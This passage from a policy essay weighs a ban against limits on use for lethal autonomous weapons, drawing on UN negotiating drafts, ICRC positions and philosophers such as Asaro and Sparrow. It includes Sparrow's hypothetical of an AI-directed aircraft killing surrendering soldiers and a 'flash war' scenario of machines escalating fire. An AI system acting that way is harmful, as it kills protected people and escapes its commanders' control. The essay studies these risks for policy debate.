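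The enemy will also try to make the weapon less accurate. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other deception among its reasons for thinking autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Beta could build decoy bunkers to waste Alpha's munitions, or paint its lorries to resemble commercial ones. Bad weather may push the false-match rate above the rate measured in trials. The calculation also leaves out harm from correct matches, such as the death of a family living beside a real radar or of a tank crew that has just surrendered.

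### No change of mission without a human

The December draft required that a system not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters, which include the types of target and the area, without human intervention. It specifically mentioned machine learning in real time. Without this rule the other limits would have little effect, because a weapon sent to find radars within a 4 km² box could start looking for radar crews or search the next valley.

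The rule allows a manufacturer to train a recognition model on thousands of images if the model is fixed before the weapon enters service. It prohibits a model that keeps learning during the flight if that learning significantly alters what the weapon will attack. The ICRC considers weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature if their functioning can change after an attack has begun. Even when a model is fixed, an engineer may be unable to explain why it matches one vehicle and ignores another, so the rule does not replace a requirement for predictability.

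The user gives up some adaptability. If Beta starts covering its tanks with netting that the weapon does not recognise, a learning system might adjust in flight, but a fixed one would need new software. A drone that has lost its link also cannot receive permission for a new task, so if it finds no targets in its area, it has to return or destroy itself.

The rule fails when the original parameters are too loose. A weapon told to attack any vehicle in a province for a week can do a lot of damage without changing its instructions. Governments could also interpret "significantly" generously.

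According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate said on the last evening of the September session that Turkey understands the group's paragraph on control as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Including self-protection could matter a great deal, because if a commander authorises a drone to attack whatever fires at it, the drone's targets will depend on who shoots, even though its parameters never change.

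### Switching the weapon off

The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Deactivation lets a person respond to something that happens during the mission, such as a school bus driving into the search area. A self-destruct timer only prevents the weapon from remaining dangerous afterwards, as mines do. Under the draft's "and/or", a timer alone would be enough. The ICRC is stricter and accepts self-destruction only as a fallback. It also wants a backup that stops the weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched.

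Limits of this kind date back at least to a 1907 convention on naval mines, in which states required automatic contact mines to become harmless when the user lost control of them.

Deactivating a weapon remotely requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam and perhaps trace, and a person who is free to watch the weapon. A timer needs neither, so jamming does not stop it. But it does not protect a bus that enters the area before the time runs out.

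An off-switch is also of little value if nobody has time to use it. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) summarises a May 2025 meeting at which Human Rights Watch said that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to intervene. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop its missile-defence gun, while the operator of a slow loitering munition may have several minutes before the final dive but almost no time after it begins.

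The switch alone does not satisfy the law either. In the ICRC's view, an attacker must still take every feasible precaution, including those that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If Alpha could attack the convoy with a piloted drone whose operator can see the road and call off the attack, the law may require it to use that drone. That would make the autonomous weapon a last resort wherever civilians are nearby and the radio link works. Jamming may be common enough to limit how often this restriction applies.

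### Judgement, control and when a person exercises them

Delegations often use "human judgement and control" as a single phrase, but they distinguish the two terms when asked. At the May 2025 consultation, South Africa and Australia both described judgement as the decision to use a particular weapon in a particular operation. South Africa described control as direct operation of the weapon and oversight throughout the targeting process. Australia's description of control included testing the weapon and setting its parameters, so in its view much of the control takes place before launch. Persi Paoli and colleagues similarly note that people often take "control" to mean operating the weapon directly, while "judgement" covers the wider decisions that lead to the use of force, starting with the design of the system.

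In den Bosch asked at the consultation whether people must exercise direct control while the weapon selects and engages its target. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law does not always require it. France wanted commanders to define the mission in advance, with limits on time, space and objectives, and operators to be able to monitor the weapon's reliability during use. Some situations would call for more, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon when feasible. The ICRC wanted users to control the weapon's effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, but it did not ask for direct physical control at all times. Russia named nearly the same measures, including limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but insisted that each state should choose its own.

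Human Rights Watch disagreed. It argued that meaningful control must be exercised at the time of the attack, not long before, because the user must decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in circumstances that change quickly.

Control exercised in advance consists of the limits on targets, area, time and number, together with the testing that shows how the weapon behaves within them. A commander who allows 4 km² and half an hour has much more control than one who allows a province and a week, yet both can say they exercised human control before launch. Agreement on the phrase "human control" therefore settles little until states also agree how tight the limits must be. The United States, which wanted existing requirements set out in detail instead, similarly complained that governments understand the phrase differently. Article 36 replied that the phrase was an "overarching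 shorthand" and that the draft gave it content through specific rules. Both therefore thought the specific rules mattered most, though they disagreed about how far those rules should go beyond existing law.

Direct control would answer Human Rights Watch's objection, but it would make the weapon much less useful. Direct control needs a radio link and enough operators, and it works only at a pace people can follow. If a person must approve every strike, the weapon is not operating autonomously, so for weapons that strike only occasionally, a strict requirement of direct control would come close to a ban.

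Most delegations said the amount of human control should depend on the context. Ireland suggested that a system on the open sea, with few civilians around, might need less direct control than one in a city, and that targets that are harder to distinguish need more human judgement. Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon developed for empty places is likely to spread elsewhere. It argued that the available human control should determine which contexts are suitable, not the other way round.

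The convoy shows how that might work within one operation. A commander can decide beforehand to attack the armoured escorts at the canal bridge at a chosen hour. If the road were clear, the commander might leave the final matching of an armoured vehicle to the weapon. But nobody knows in advance which commercial lorry holds the munitions, so any lawful attack on it needs new information and somebody to assess it.

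New wording in September 2026 referred to "control and human judgment", which could suggest that only the judgement has to be human. Human Rights Watch asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. According to the United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the original order but could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey recorded a narrower understanding, saying that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a commander who authorises broad parameters in the morning could claim to have supplied the necessary control over whatever the weapon attacks in the afternoon.

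## The case for a complete ban

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, calls in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) for a treaty that would prohibit taking any human life without an informed human decision about that life. The person deciding would need the training, information and time to deliberate, and would have to answer for the result. Clicking through a list of suggested targets would not meet this standard, nor would authorising broad parameters in the morning for attacks that kill people in the afternoon.

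People who want a complete ban usually combine this moral claim with three others: no one can fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, the weapons make wars easier to start and harder to stop, and a simple prohibition lasts longer than a complicated set of limits. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, and they do not all justify banning the same weapons.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

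Asaro starts from soldiers' existing legal duties. Under ICRC guidance, a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting if their act is likely to do enough military harm, causes that harm directly, and is intended to help one side against the other. Applying these tests requires soldiers to judge a stranger's motives and how a battle is likely to go. Asaro concludes that the laws of war oblige soldiers to deliberate as well as to reach the right answer, and that only a person can deliberate in the required sense. He compares this to a trial, where the accused may appeal to someone able to ask whether the rule fits the case. In his view, no degree of accuracy would make a program an acceptable judge. He also argues that a commander cannot delegate the decision to a machine, because military authority passes only to another responsible person, whom the commander must then supervise.

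Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, applied similar reasoning to soldiers. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked whether it might be wrong to let a machine kill anyone, including enemy fighters, even if it obeyed the laws of war and saved lives overall. If it is wrong, he wrote, no level of technical competence can justify it. He argued that a person should have to decide on each death and bear the moral burden of it. He added that human soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum never would. Human Rights Watch has since argued that these weapons dehumanise their targets because algorithms reduce people to data points.

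Armies, however, have long killed people without considering them one by one. An artillery crew shelling a map reference knows almost nothing about the soldiers in the trench there. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher and co-founder of Asaro's committee, argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response with the same main title, argued that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

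A defender of the ban can reply that the artillery commander at least chose that trench at that moment, while someone who launches a searching drone may not know where, when or whom it will strike. This is true, but the difference is one of degree, and it shrinks when the drone searches a smaller area for less time. *Crimes of dispassion* also argues that autonomous weapons turn killing into an authorised routine, and that this wears down the moral restraint of the people who use them. That could well happen, but the argument depends on how armies behave, not on a principle about machines.

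The harder objection is that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Heyns conceded that a frightened soldier may shoot an unidentified person at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. Asaro replies that any system better than people at recognising civilians could help a human decide instead of replacing one. This works for an aircraft with a reliable radio link, but if a drone's link is jammed, the army must either let the drone decide or call off its attack. An army that calls off the drone may fire shells instead, which may be no safer for nearby civilians.

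The dignity claim gives no reason to ban guns that shoot down missiles, because a missile has no dignity. Asaro accepted that a treaty might exempt missile defences and reactive armour, the explosive panels that protect a tank from incoming projectiles. But his principle covers much more than anti-personnel autonomous weapons, since nobody decides on the deaths of a tank crew killed by a drone that searches for tanks, or of the soldiers operating a radar that a Harpy finds. Anyone who would ban only weapons with human target profiles has to explain why it matters whether the sensor was looking for people or objects. On Human Rights Watch's version of the claim, it matters because the wrong lies in sorting people into targets by their data, which does not happen to the tank crew. This distinction is coherent, but it might not persuade the crew, since nobody decides on their deaths either.

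### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. The aircraft did not malfunction. Its system had identified the soldiers as surrendering and may have calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when the system made the decision.

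Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people. The programmers may have warned the buyer of that risk, and if the system learns from experience, they could not predict or control what it did. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire, but if the weapon really chose its own target, Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the officer for that choice. To punish the machine, people would have to believe that it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. If it could, an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to war in place of a soldier.

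Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, out of respect for the dead and their relatives and because prosecutions are impossible otherwise. His closest comparison for autonomous weapons is with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commander's full control but are not mature enough to bear the blame. Using autonomous weapons would therefore be unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

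Several philosophers think officers can still be held responsible. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility among many people, each of whom can answer for a part. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea that a responsibility gap makes autonomous weapons wrong in principle. Heyns listed practical remedies, such as naming a responsible person before each use, fitting recorders and reviewing the footage of every lethal strike, but he was not sure they would be enough. The law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it, and few commanders could understand the weapon's programming. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would usually have to do so in a foreign country and often could not afford it.

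Much depends on the kind of machine. Sparrow was writing about systems with something like beliefs and desires, and he said that existing autonomous weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. An officer who sends one of today's weapons to search a busy road for ten hours, knowing that it misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, is reckless in a familiar way. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when a careful officer uses a well-tested weapon and an unforeseen fault makes it destroy a bus. Nobody may be guilty of a crime then, just as nobody may be when a shell falls short. Autonomous weapons would be worse than shells if their design were so opaque that unforeseen faults became normal.

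The responsibility claim therefore supports a ban on unpredictable systems, whatever their targets, but not on the Harpy, whose users can say in advance what it will attack. It also gives no special reason to ban weapons aimed at people. A gun set to fire at everyone who enters a fenced strip of ground would be predictable, and the officer who switched it on would be responsible for everyone it killed.

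### Easier wars, wider spread and fights at machine speed

A government that sends machines to war instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to its voters. Heyns observed that people often defend uncrewed weapons as preferable to sending troops. But where voters would never have supported an invasion, he argued, the real alternative may be not to attack at all. Even if each war killed fewer people, the total could still rise because there might be more wars. Critics replied that the same reasoning would be grounds for condemning guided bombs and everything else that protects the soldiers using it. Heyns answered that lowering a soldier's risk differs from removing one side from danger altogether, and he doubted whether the latter should still be called war.

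His distinction is too broad, since it also covers remotely controlled drones, whose pilots are already out of danger. Autonomy changes how many aircraft a government can send and where, because the government no longer needs a pilot for each one or a radio link to the place it wants to strike. Heyns expected this to appeal especially to governments that carry out targeted killings abroad.

He also expected the weapons to spread to other states and to armed groups that ignore the rules. It is uncertain whether a ban would slow this spread. Asaro says that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions made those weapons harder to produce at a profit, even though some armies kept using them. Many parts of an autonomous weapon, such as cameras, processors and image-recognition software, also have civilian uses. Heyns acknowledged this and reported experts' advice to regulate intent or use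 instead of the technology, which is closer to the case for limits than to the case for a ban.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, had argued that autonomous weapons would arrive inevitably and in small steps, making a ban unworkable. Asaro replied that inventing a technology does not guarantee its adoption, and gave the electric car as an example, though electric cars have since become common. His stronger argument was that gradual development is a reason to set a limit early, because each step looks acceptable compared with the last. He also argued that states could ban the weapons even after armies had begun to use them.

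To illustrate the danger of speed, Asaro cites the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped to drive the Dow Jones index down by about 1,000 points. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written two books on military AI, raised the possibility of a similar "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, but there is no equivalent way to suspend a battle. Suppose a ship's defences mistake a patrol drone for an attacker and destroy it. The other side's drones return fire, and the ship's defences respond. By the time either captain understands what happened, sailors may be dead and both governments under pressure to retaliate.

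Leaders who know that machines make mistakes might become more careful about relying on them, but Horowitz (2026) says that researchers lack the evidence to test this. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, deals with AI in nuclear systems and not with autonomous weapons as such. He expects the danger to be greatest early on, when users overrate a new system and stop looking for its errors. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that a computer's warning of American missiles was false, and a more trusting officer might have passed it on. Horowitz suggests an agreement for sharing information about incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Sparrow gives a reason to doubt that caution would last. If one side's weapons stop waiting for human approval, the other side's will be too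 slow unless they do the same.

Unlike the arguments about dignity and responsibility, the escalation argument applies most strongly to weapons that attack ships, aircraft and other drones. A drone hunting infantry in a trench is unlikely to start a war, because one is already under way. Heyns thought that a system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the laws of war, but such a system would also turn one mistaken shot into an exchange of fire. Even so, a complete ban has serious drawbacks as a remedy. A rule that lets a ship's gun destroy a missile but leaves any attack on the launcher to a person would deal with much of the problem.

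### "No gas" and "some gas"

Someone who accepts every objection so far might still prefer a total ban because they think nobody will keep to anything more complicated. Thomas Schelling, an American economist and nuclear strategist, gave the classic reason in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Schelling thought the 1925 protocol against gas could not explain this by itself, because only the threat of gas in return enforced it.

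Enemies who limit how they fight can hardly negotiate during the war. Each has to guess what the other will accept, mostly from the other's actions, so they need a line that both will recognise without discussing it. "No gas" is such a line, but a rule allowing some gas raises questions about how much, where and against whom, and each side may answer differently. Partial limits also tend to loosen. Schelling imagined a government that allows itself one nuclear strike on a uniquely important target, then finds a second target almost as compelling, and a third.

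Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a review of past agreements for CNAS, likewise concluded that complete bans have generally lasted better than rules permitting a weapon in some circumstances, though there are exceptions. They found that success depended on whether each side feared retaliation and knew what the other expected, and that a treaty's legal status made little difference.

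Limits on autonomous weapons are much like a rule allowing "some gas", because it is hard to tell whether the other side has broken them. Suppose two armies agree to use these weapons only against objects that are military by nature, and one finds a burnt-out bread van behind its lines. The enemy may have broken the agreement, or its software may have misidentified the van as a rocket launcher, and the army cannot find out which. If its own officers have been asking for months for permission to attack supply vans, the incident gives them an argument for it.

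A complete ban would avoid disputes over which vehicles count as targets, but violations would still be hard to detect. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, but they often cannot tell whether a person or a program selected them as targets. A ban also needs a clear definition. Scharre and Lamberth write that "No AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about what AI is. "No autonomous weapons" is clearer, but the Geneva group spent years on a definition, and the result depends on whether a human determined a "specific group of targets". Armies could not have arrived at that rule by watching each other, as they do in Schelling's account.

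Ban advocates can reply that the cluster munitions convention also has exceptions. Scharre and Lamberth think that its drafters, like those of the mine ban, put the exceptions in the definitions because an absolute rule stigmatises a weapon more. They doubt that this works for new technology, because drafters usually misjudge how it will develop. They would base bans on new technology on a weapon's purpose, as states did for lasers intended to cause permanent blindness.

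The bigger difficulty for a complete ban is that armed forces already use autonomous weapons. Schelling's examples all depend on nobody having used the weapon in that war, and navies have used radar-guided guns for more than forty years. A treaty that exempts these guns permits some autonomous weapons rather than none, and negotiators must then settle how many other defensive weapons to exempt. "No machine may target people" is still a possible limit, because it needs few exceptions and most armies say they have not broken it. It fits Schelling's reasoning better than a complete ban does, although an army would still struggle to tell which of its dead a machine had targeted.

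### How the demand for a ban changed

In 2009 Asaro, Sparrow and their two co-founders proposed discussing a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous uncrewed systems. The idea reached a wide public in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The report urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. It treated them as weapons of the future, and Stop Killer Robots' summary of *Losing Humanity* (2012) mentions expert predictions that they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. A ban seemed easy to accept then, since no government would have to give up weapons it already had.

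The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London on 23 April 2013 under a steering committee of nine organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus*. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that the campaign called for a pre-emptive ban on development, production and use. Heyns was more cautious that spring, asking each state to declare a moratorium until governments had agreed on a framework and leaving open whether the framework should be a ban. In April 2016, Human Rights Watch was still asking for a treaty against all fully autonomous weapons. Reason's *Killer Robots* quoted its statement to argue that a ban was premature.

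Stop Killer Robots now supports the two-tier approach, with the same two bans that Article 36 proposes. Its website, where it published *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* during the November 2026 review conference, describes the policy as new law "to ensure human control over force". The site still uses the campaign's older language in a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots".

The move from the 2012 demand for a ban to the two-tier approach is partly a change of vocabulary. "Fully autonomous weapons" suggested robots that did not yet exist, and Asaro was already willing to exempt missile defences in 2012. Diplomats later adopted a definition broad enough to cover the Phalanx, and few campaigners had ever wanted to ban everything within it. But the campaigners also made a real concession. A treaty based on the 2012 demand would have forbidden a drone that searches for tanks, while the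 two-tier approach would let an army use one within limits.

On 25 August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint appeal first made in 2023. They described machines targeting humans as a "moral red line" that the world was "dangerously close to crossing". They also argued that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and responsibility harder to establish. From these arguments, most of which ban advocates also make, they concluded that states should negotiate a binding treaty of "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

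The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) reported that the joint appeal by UN Secretary-General Guterres and the ICRC stopped short of a blanket ban. The appeal does not name the weapons to prohibit. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* identifies them as unpredictable and anti-personnel systems, the two classes the ICRC has long wanted to ban. JURIST also reports that Guterres had earlier called for a global ban and described the weapons as "morally repugnant". He may still hold that opinion and have asked for less because he was appealing jointly with the ICRC, three months before a conference that decides by consensus.

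O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* argues that law and ethics require a complete ban, and that states may not reinterpret fundamental principles to keep up with weapons technology. Governments' positions are less clear. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted thirty that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, among them Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. The count included China, although China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. The term "fully autonomous weapons" did not clearly cover the guns already on warships, so the list does not show that the thirty governments would have scrapped those guns.

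Austria, for example, has since worked for the two-tier approach, though a government may pursue a weaker measure while still preferring a complete ban.

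## The case for limits on use instead of a ban

The two-tier approach that Austria supports would let armies keep most of their autonomous weapons, subject to conditions. People who prefer conditions to a complete ban usually make some or all of four claims:

- Armed forces already use autonomous weapons that almost nobody objects to, so a complete ban would either cover too much or need exceptions.
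- The danger to civilians depends more on where an army uses the weapon, and against what, than on the weapon itself.
- Some autonomous weapons might harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.
- The leading military powers will not give the weapons up, but they might accept conditions.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, the law professors who called autonomous weapons inevitable, made much of this argument in a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. But they opposed both a ban and a treaty limiting the weapons' use.

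### Weapons that a ban would have to exempt

Anderson and Waxman's *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* listed the Phalanx gun, the American Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome as autonomous weapons already in service. An operator switches them on and can override them, but they can fire at incoming missiles or rockets by themselves. The ICRC adds active protection systems, which tanks and other vehicles use to shoot down approaching projectiles. People often cannot approve these shots in time, so a literal ban would leave a country's ships and tank crews much more vulnerable, and few governments with a navy would sign one.

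Exempting defensive weapons from a ban would be difficult because "defensive" describes how an army uses a weapon rather than the weapon itself. A munition is being used defensively when it circles over its own side's trenches and destroys approaching vehicles. The laws of war do not separate offence from defence either, since Additional Protocol I counts violence against the enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence".

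Drafters would therefore have to write down what makes the ship's gun acceptable, and the ICRC's survey of current practice suggests which conditions they would list. Many autonomous weapons are fixed in place, and nearly all have a human supervisor who can intervene. Militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, and mostly use them where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. A treaty that exempted weapons meeting these conditions would be a set of limits on targets, places and supervision, even if it were called a ban.

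Ban advocates can fairly reply that the two approaches still treat new weapons differently. A ban with exceptions makes a newly invented weapon illegal until states agree to exempt it, while a treaty of limits allows it as long as its users keep to the conditions. The Geneva group needed almost nine years to agree on its text, so this difference could decide whether an army may use a new weapon for a decade. This is a good reason for campaigners to prefer a ban with exceptions and for armies to refuse one.

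Drafters could also narrow the definition so that the ban doesn't cover the accepted weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that every added condition excludes some class of systems that plausibly belongs. Defining the weapons by their momentary use would include too much. If an insurgent rammed the gates of a military base with a driverless car, the car would count as an autonomous weapon system for that one operation. The paper recommends writing definitions for specific purposes instead.

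That advice helps anyone who wants to ban only anti-personnel autonomous weapons. A definition limited to weapons whose target profiles represent people excludes the Phalanx, the Patriot and the Harpy without naming them. The breadth argument therefore defeats a complete ban but barely weakens the case for this narrower one. Anderson and Waxman also expected that states would never agree on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon. States have since agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon, but that was easier because the definition prohibits nothing.

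### The same weapon at sea and in a city

Anderson and Waxman thought it a mistake to judge autonomous weapons by the hardest setting for them. A weapon that attacks submarines at sea will meet few civilians, while one that fights infantry in a town may meet hundreds. They expected law-abiding armies to start with simple built-in rules, such as that the weapon must hold fire, or ask a person, if it detects any human within a set distance of the target.

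A rule like this replaces a hard legal judgement with a detection task. The weapon does not have to determine whether a bystander is a civilian or how much harm would be excessive, because any bystander stops the attack. But a camera cannot see people indoors, and a weapon that senses only radar signals cannot detect people at all. An enemy who learned of the rule could also protect its radars by posting a sentry beside each one.

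Whether existing law permits the use of an autonomous weapon already depends largely on the setting. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) accepts that the laws of war do not prohibit all autonomous weapons in all circumstances. Those laws require control over a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. The ICRC's later position paper gives the example of a weapon used against enemy troop carriers. If civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate, but the same weapon might be lawful in an empty desert.

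But some dangers exist wherever the weapon is used. Soldiers can surrender in a desert too, and some systems may be unpredictable to their users in any setting. The claim about setting is therefore convincing for predictable weapons that attack objects, but much weaker for other weapons.

Limiting where armies may use a weapon also does little to control who buys it. Anderson and Waxman predicted that somebody would eventually build and sell a weapon for crowded cities that fires at whoever is shooting and cannot take civilians into account. They pointed out that such a weapon is far easier to make than a lawful one. A government outside the treaty could buy it and ignore every condition on its use. The ICRC's 2024 wording addresses this by forbidding states to produce, stockpile or transfer the two classes of weapon the ICRC wants banned.

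Another open question is how strictly to limit where autonomous weapons may be used. Under the 2024 wording, limits would help to "avoid concentrations of civilians", while the position paper would confine the weapons to situations where civilians are not present. Using them on a country road with occasional traffic might satisfy the first wording but not the second. Much of the fighting in a land war happens in such places, so armies would find the second wording considerably harder to accept.

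### Whether autonomous weapons could spare civilians

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the view that machines could behave better in war than frightened soldiers do, and Heyns partly conceded the point. Anderson and Waxman added that machines might calculate harm to bystanders better and use less force. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they admitted that nobody could say how large the gains would be, but thought it morally wrong not to pursue them.

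All of this describes what machines might do. Testing it would require comparing autonomous and human attacks on similar targets, with similar information, and counting how often the attacker should have held fire. The long record of ships' guns cannot provide that comparison, because hardly any civilians were nearby. In September 2026, thirteen years after the Hoover essay, the Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm in war. He gave no figures.

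"Precision" can also mean either hitting what the weapon aims at, which guided weapons already do well, or aiming at the right target, which is the ability the argument depends on. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even if the system also considers clothes, gestures, height and location. It adds that the categories used in "signature strikes", which pick out people by patterns of behaviour, have left civilian men of military age less protected. A better camera does not help if the attacker needs to know something that is not visible. This objection is much weaker for tanks, which can be recognised by their appearance.

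The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Suppose an autonomous drone makes half as many wrongful attacks per flight as a piloted one. If the army can fly three times as many drones because it no longer needs a pilot for each, wrongful attacks rise by half. Civilians could still be better off if the extra flights replaced artillery fire, but not if they added to it.

The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians better than soldiers do is also in tension with the limits it is meant to support. If it were true, the benefit would be greatest in towns, where the ICRC would forbid the weapons. Evidence of precision would therefore count against strict limits almost as much as against a ban. Anderson and Waxman avoid this inconsistency by rejecting both strict limits and a ban.

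Another advantage of limits on use over a complete ban is that they leave armies free to test the weapons. Anderson and Waxman worried that if states prohibited research as well, nobody would ever learn what benefits they had given up. An army could also gather evidence with a small scout robot that looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. If the robot's suggestions proved more reliable than the soldiers' own judgement over many real encounters, governments would have a reason to reconsider the limit.

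### What the military powers would accept

Anderson and Waxman based their argument partly on history. Some states tried to prohibit submarines and military aircraft, but the prohibitions eroded because the weapons were too useful, and only rules for using them survived. They acknowledged that the ban on poison gas had lasted reasonably well, and regarded the treaty against anti-personnel mines as an exception. They expected autonomous weapons to follow the same course as submarines, since the states most likely to build them would see little reason to stop.

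The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* also calls a ban unachievable and argues that states should instead develop good practice under existing law. *Warfare* (2026) notes that many countries support a ban but some hold out, and takes this as support for "reasonable boundaries on use". But a government's refusal to give up a weapon does not show that it would agree to restrict it.

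Anderson and Waxman thought that limits, like bans, would have little effect on the states most likely to develop the weapons. They also warned that detailed rules would soon be out of date, while rules general enough to last might be too vague to be useful. They preferred that the United States work out standards for its own weapons and persuade other countries to adopt the same standards.

Governments have been willing to set conditions for themselves. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI, and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility. The US Defense Department has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, and the latest version, from 2023, includes conditions on human judgement.

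Even non-binding joint commitments have been harder to get. More than sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a document on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed at the following summit. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing by the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds the great powers reluctant to regulate the weapons at all while they compete over technology. At the November review conference, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". The US military has meanwhile created an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *What happens when war gets automated?*, from the charitable-giving organisation Founders Pledge, takes as a sign that such weapons are now a permanent part of war.

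The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the powers should find limits easier to accept than a ban, because limits restrict them less. They may still reject limits, and they may become less willing to accept them over time. Armies are already loosening their own constraints, according to the ICRC, and each new use gives some army a reason to oppose limits.

### Whether limits make the weapons respectable

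Ban advocates have a serious objection to limits on use. A treaty that sets conditions for using a weapon also establishes that it is acceptable when its users meet them. Defence ministries can then buy it without embarrassment, and manufacturers can advertise it as compliant. Once thousands are in service, a government at war may find reasons to relax the conditions.

This kind of pressure can begin in peacetime. In January 2021 General John Murray, then head of the US Army Futures Command, doubted whether any human could keep up with a drone swarm (Defense One, 2021). He suggested that the United States discuss how much human involvement it needed in defending against one. Murray was talking about shooting down machines, which is the easiest case to justify. But an officer could use the same argument about speed to support removing the human supervisor from attacks on vehicles, and later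 from attacks on the people in them.

The objection that limits legitimize weapons has less force for weapons already in service. Navies accepted the Phalanx without a treaty, and armies have more freedom with no rules than with limits. Limits also do not necessarily prevent a later ban. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most of them banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. This precedent is not encouraging, though, because they did so after concluding that the restrictions had not protected civilians well enough.

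The objection that limits would legitimize autonomous weapons is most convincing for drones that hunt people. Most armies still say they do not use these drones, so limits could weaken an existing stigma. Rules on how long such a drone may search and how large an area it may cover would be the first international text to treat it as an ordinary weapon. The ICRC's two-tier approach avoids this by banning such drones outright. A text that set conditions without the ban would legitimize them, as campaigners fear.

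### Whether limits only repeat existing law

The other objection from supporters of a ban is that the powers may not sign limits that go much beyond existing law. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks agreed on guiding principles affirming that the laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible (Transformer, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*). Seven years later, the powers were still resisting text that went much further. The United States and Russia had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed from the September 2026 text, along with a provision for people to review targets that AI had identified, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Under one November draft of the mandate for further talks, a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new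 rules only "where necessary" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

Some of the text the two delegations deleted resembled several provisions of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the same investigation. It also reports that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, but it would lose some of that freedom if the same words appeared in an international text.

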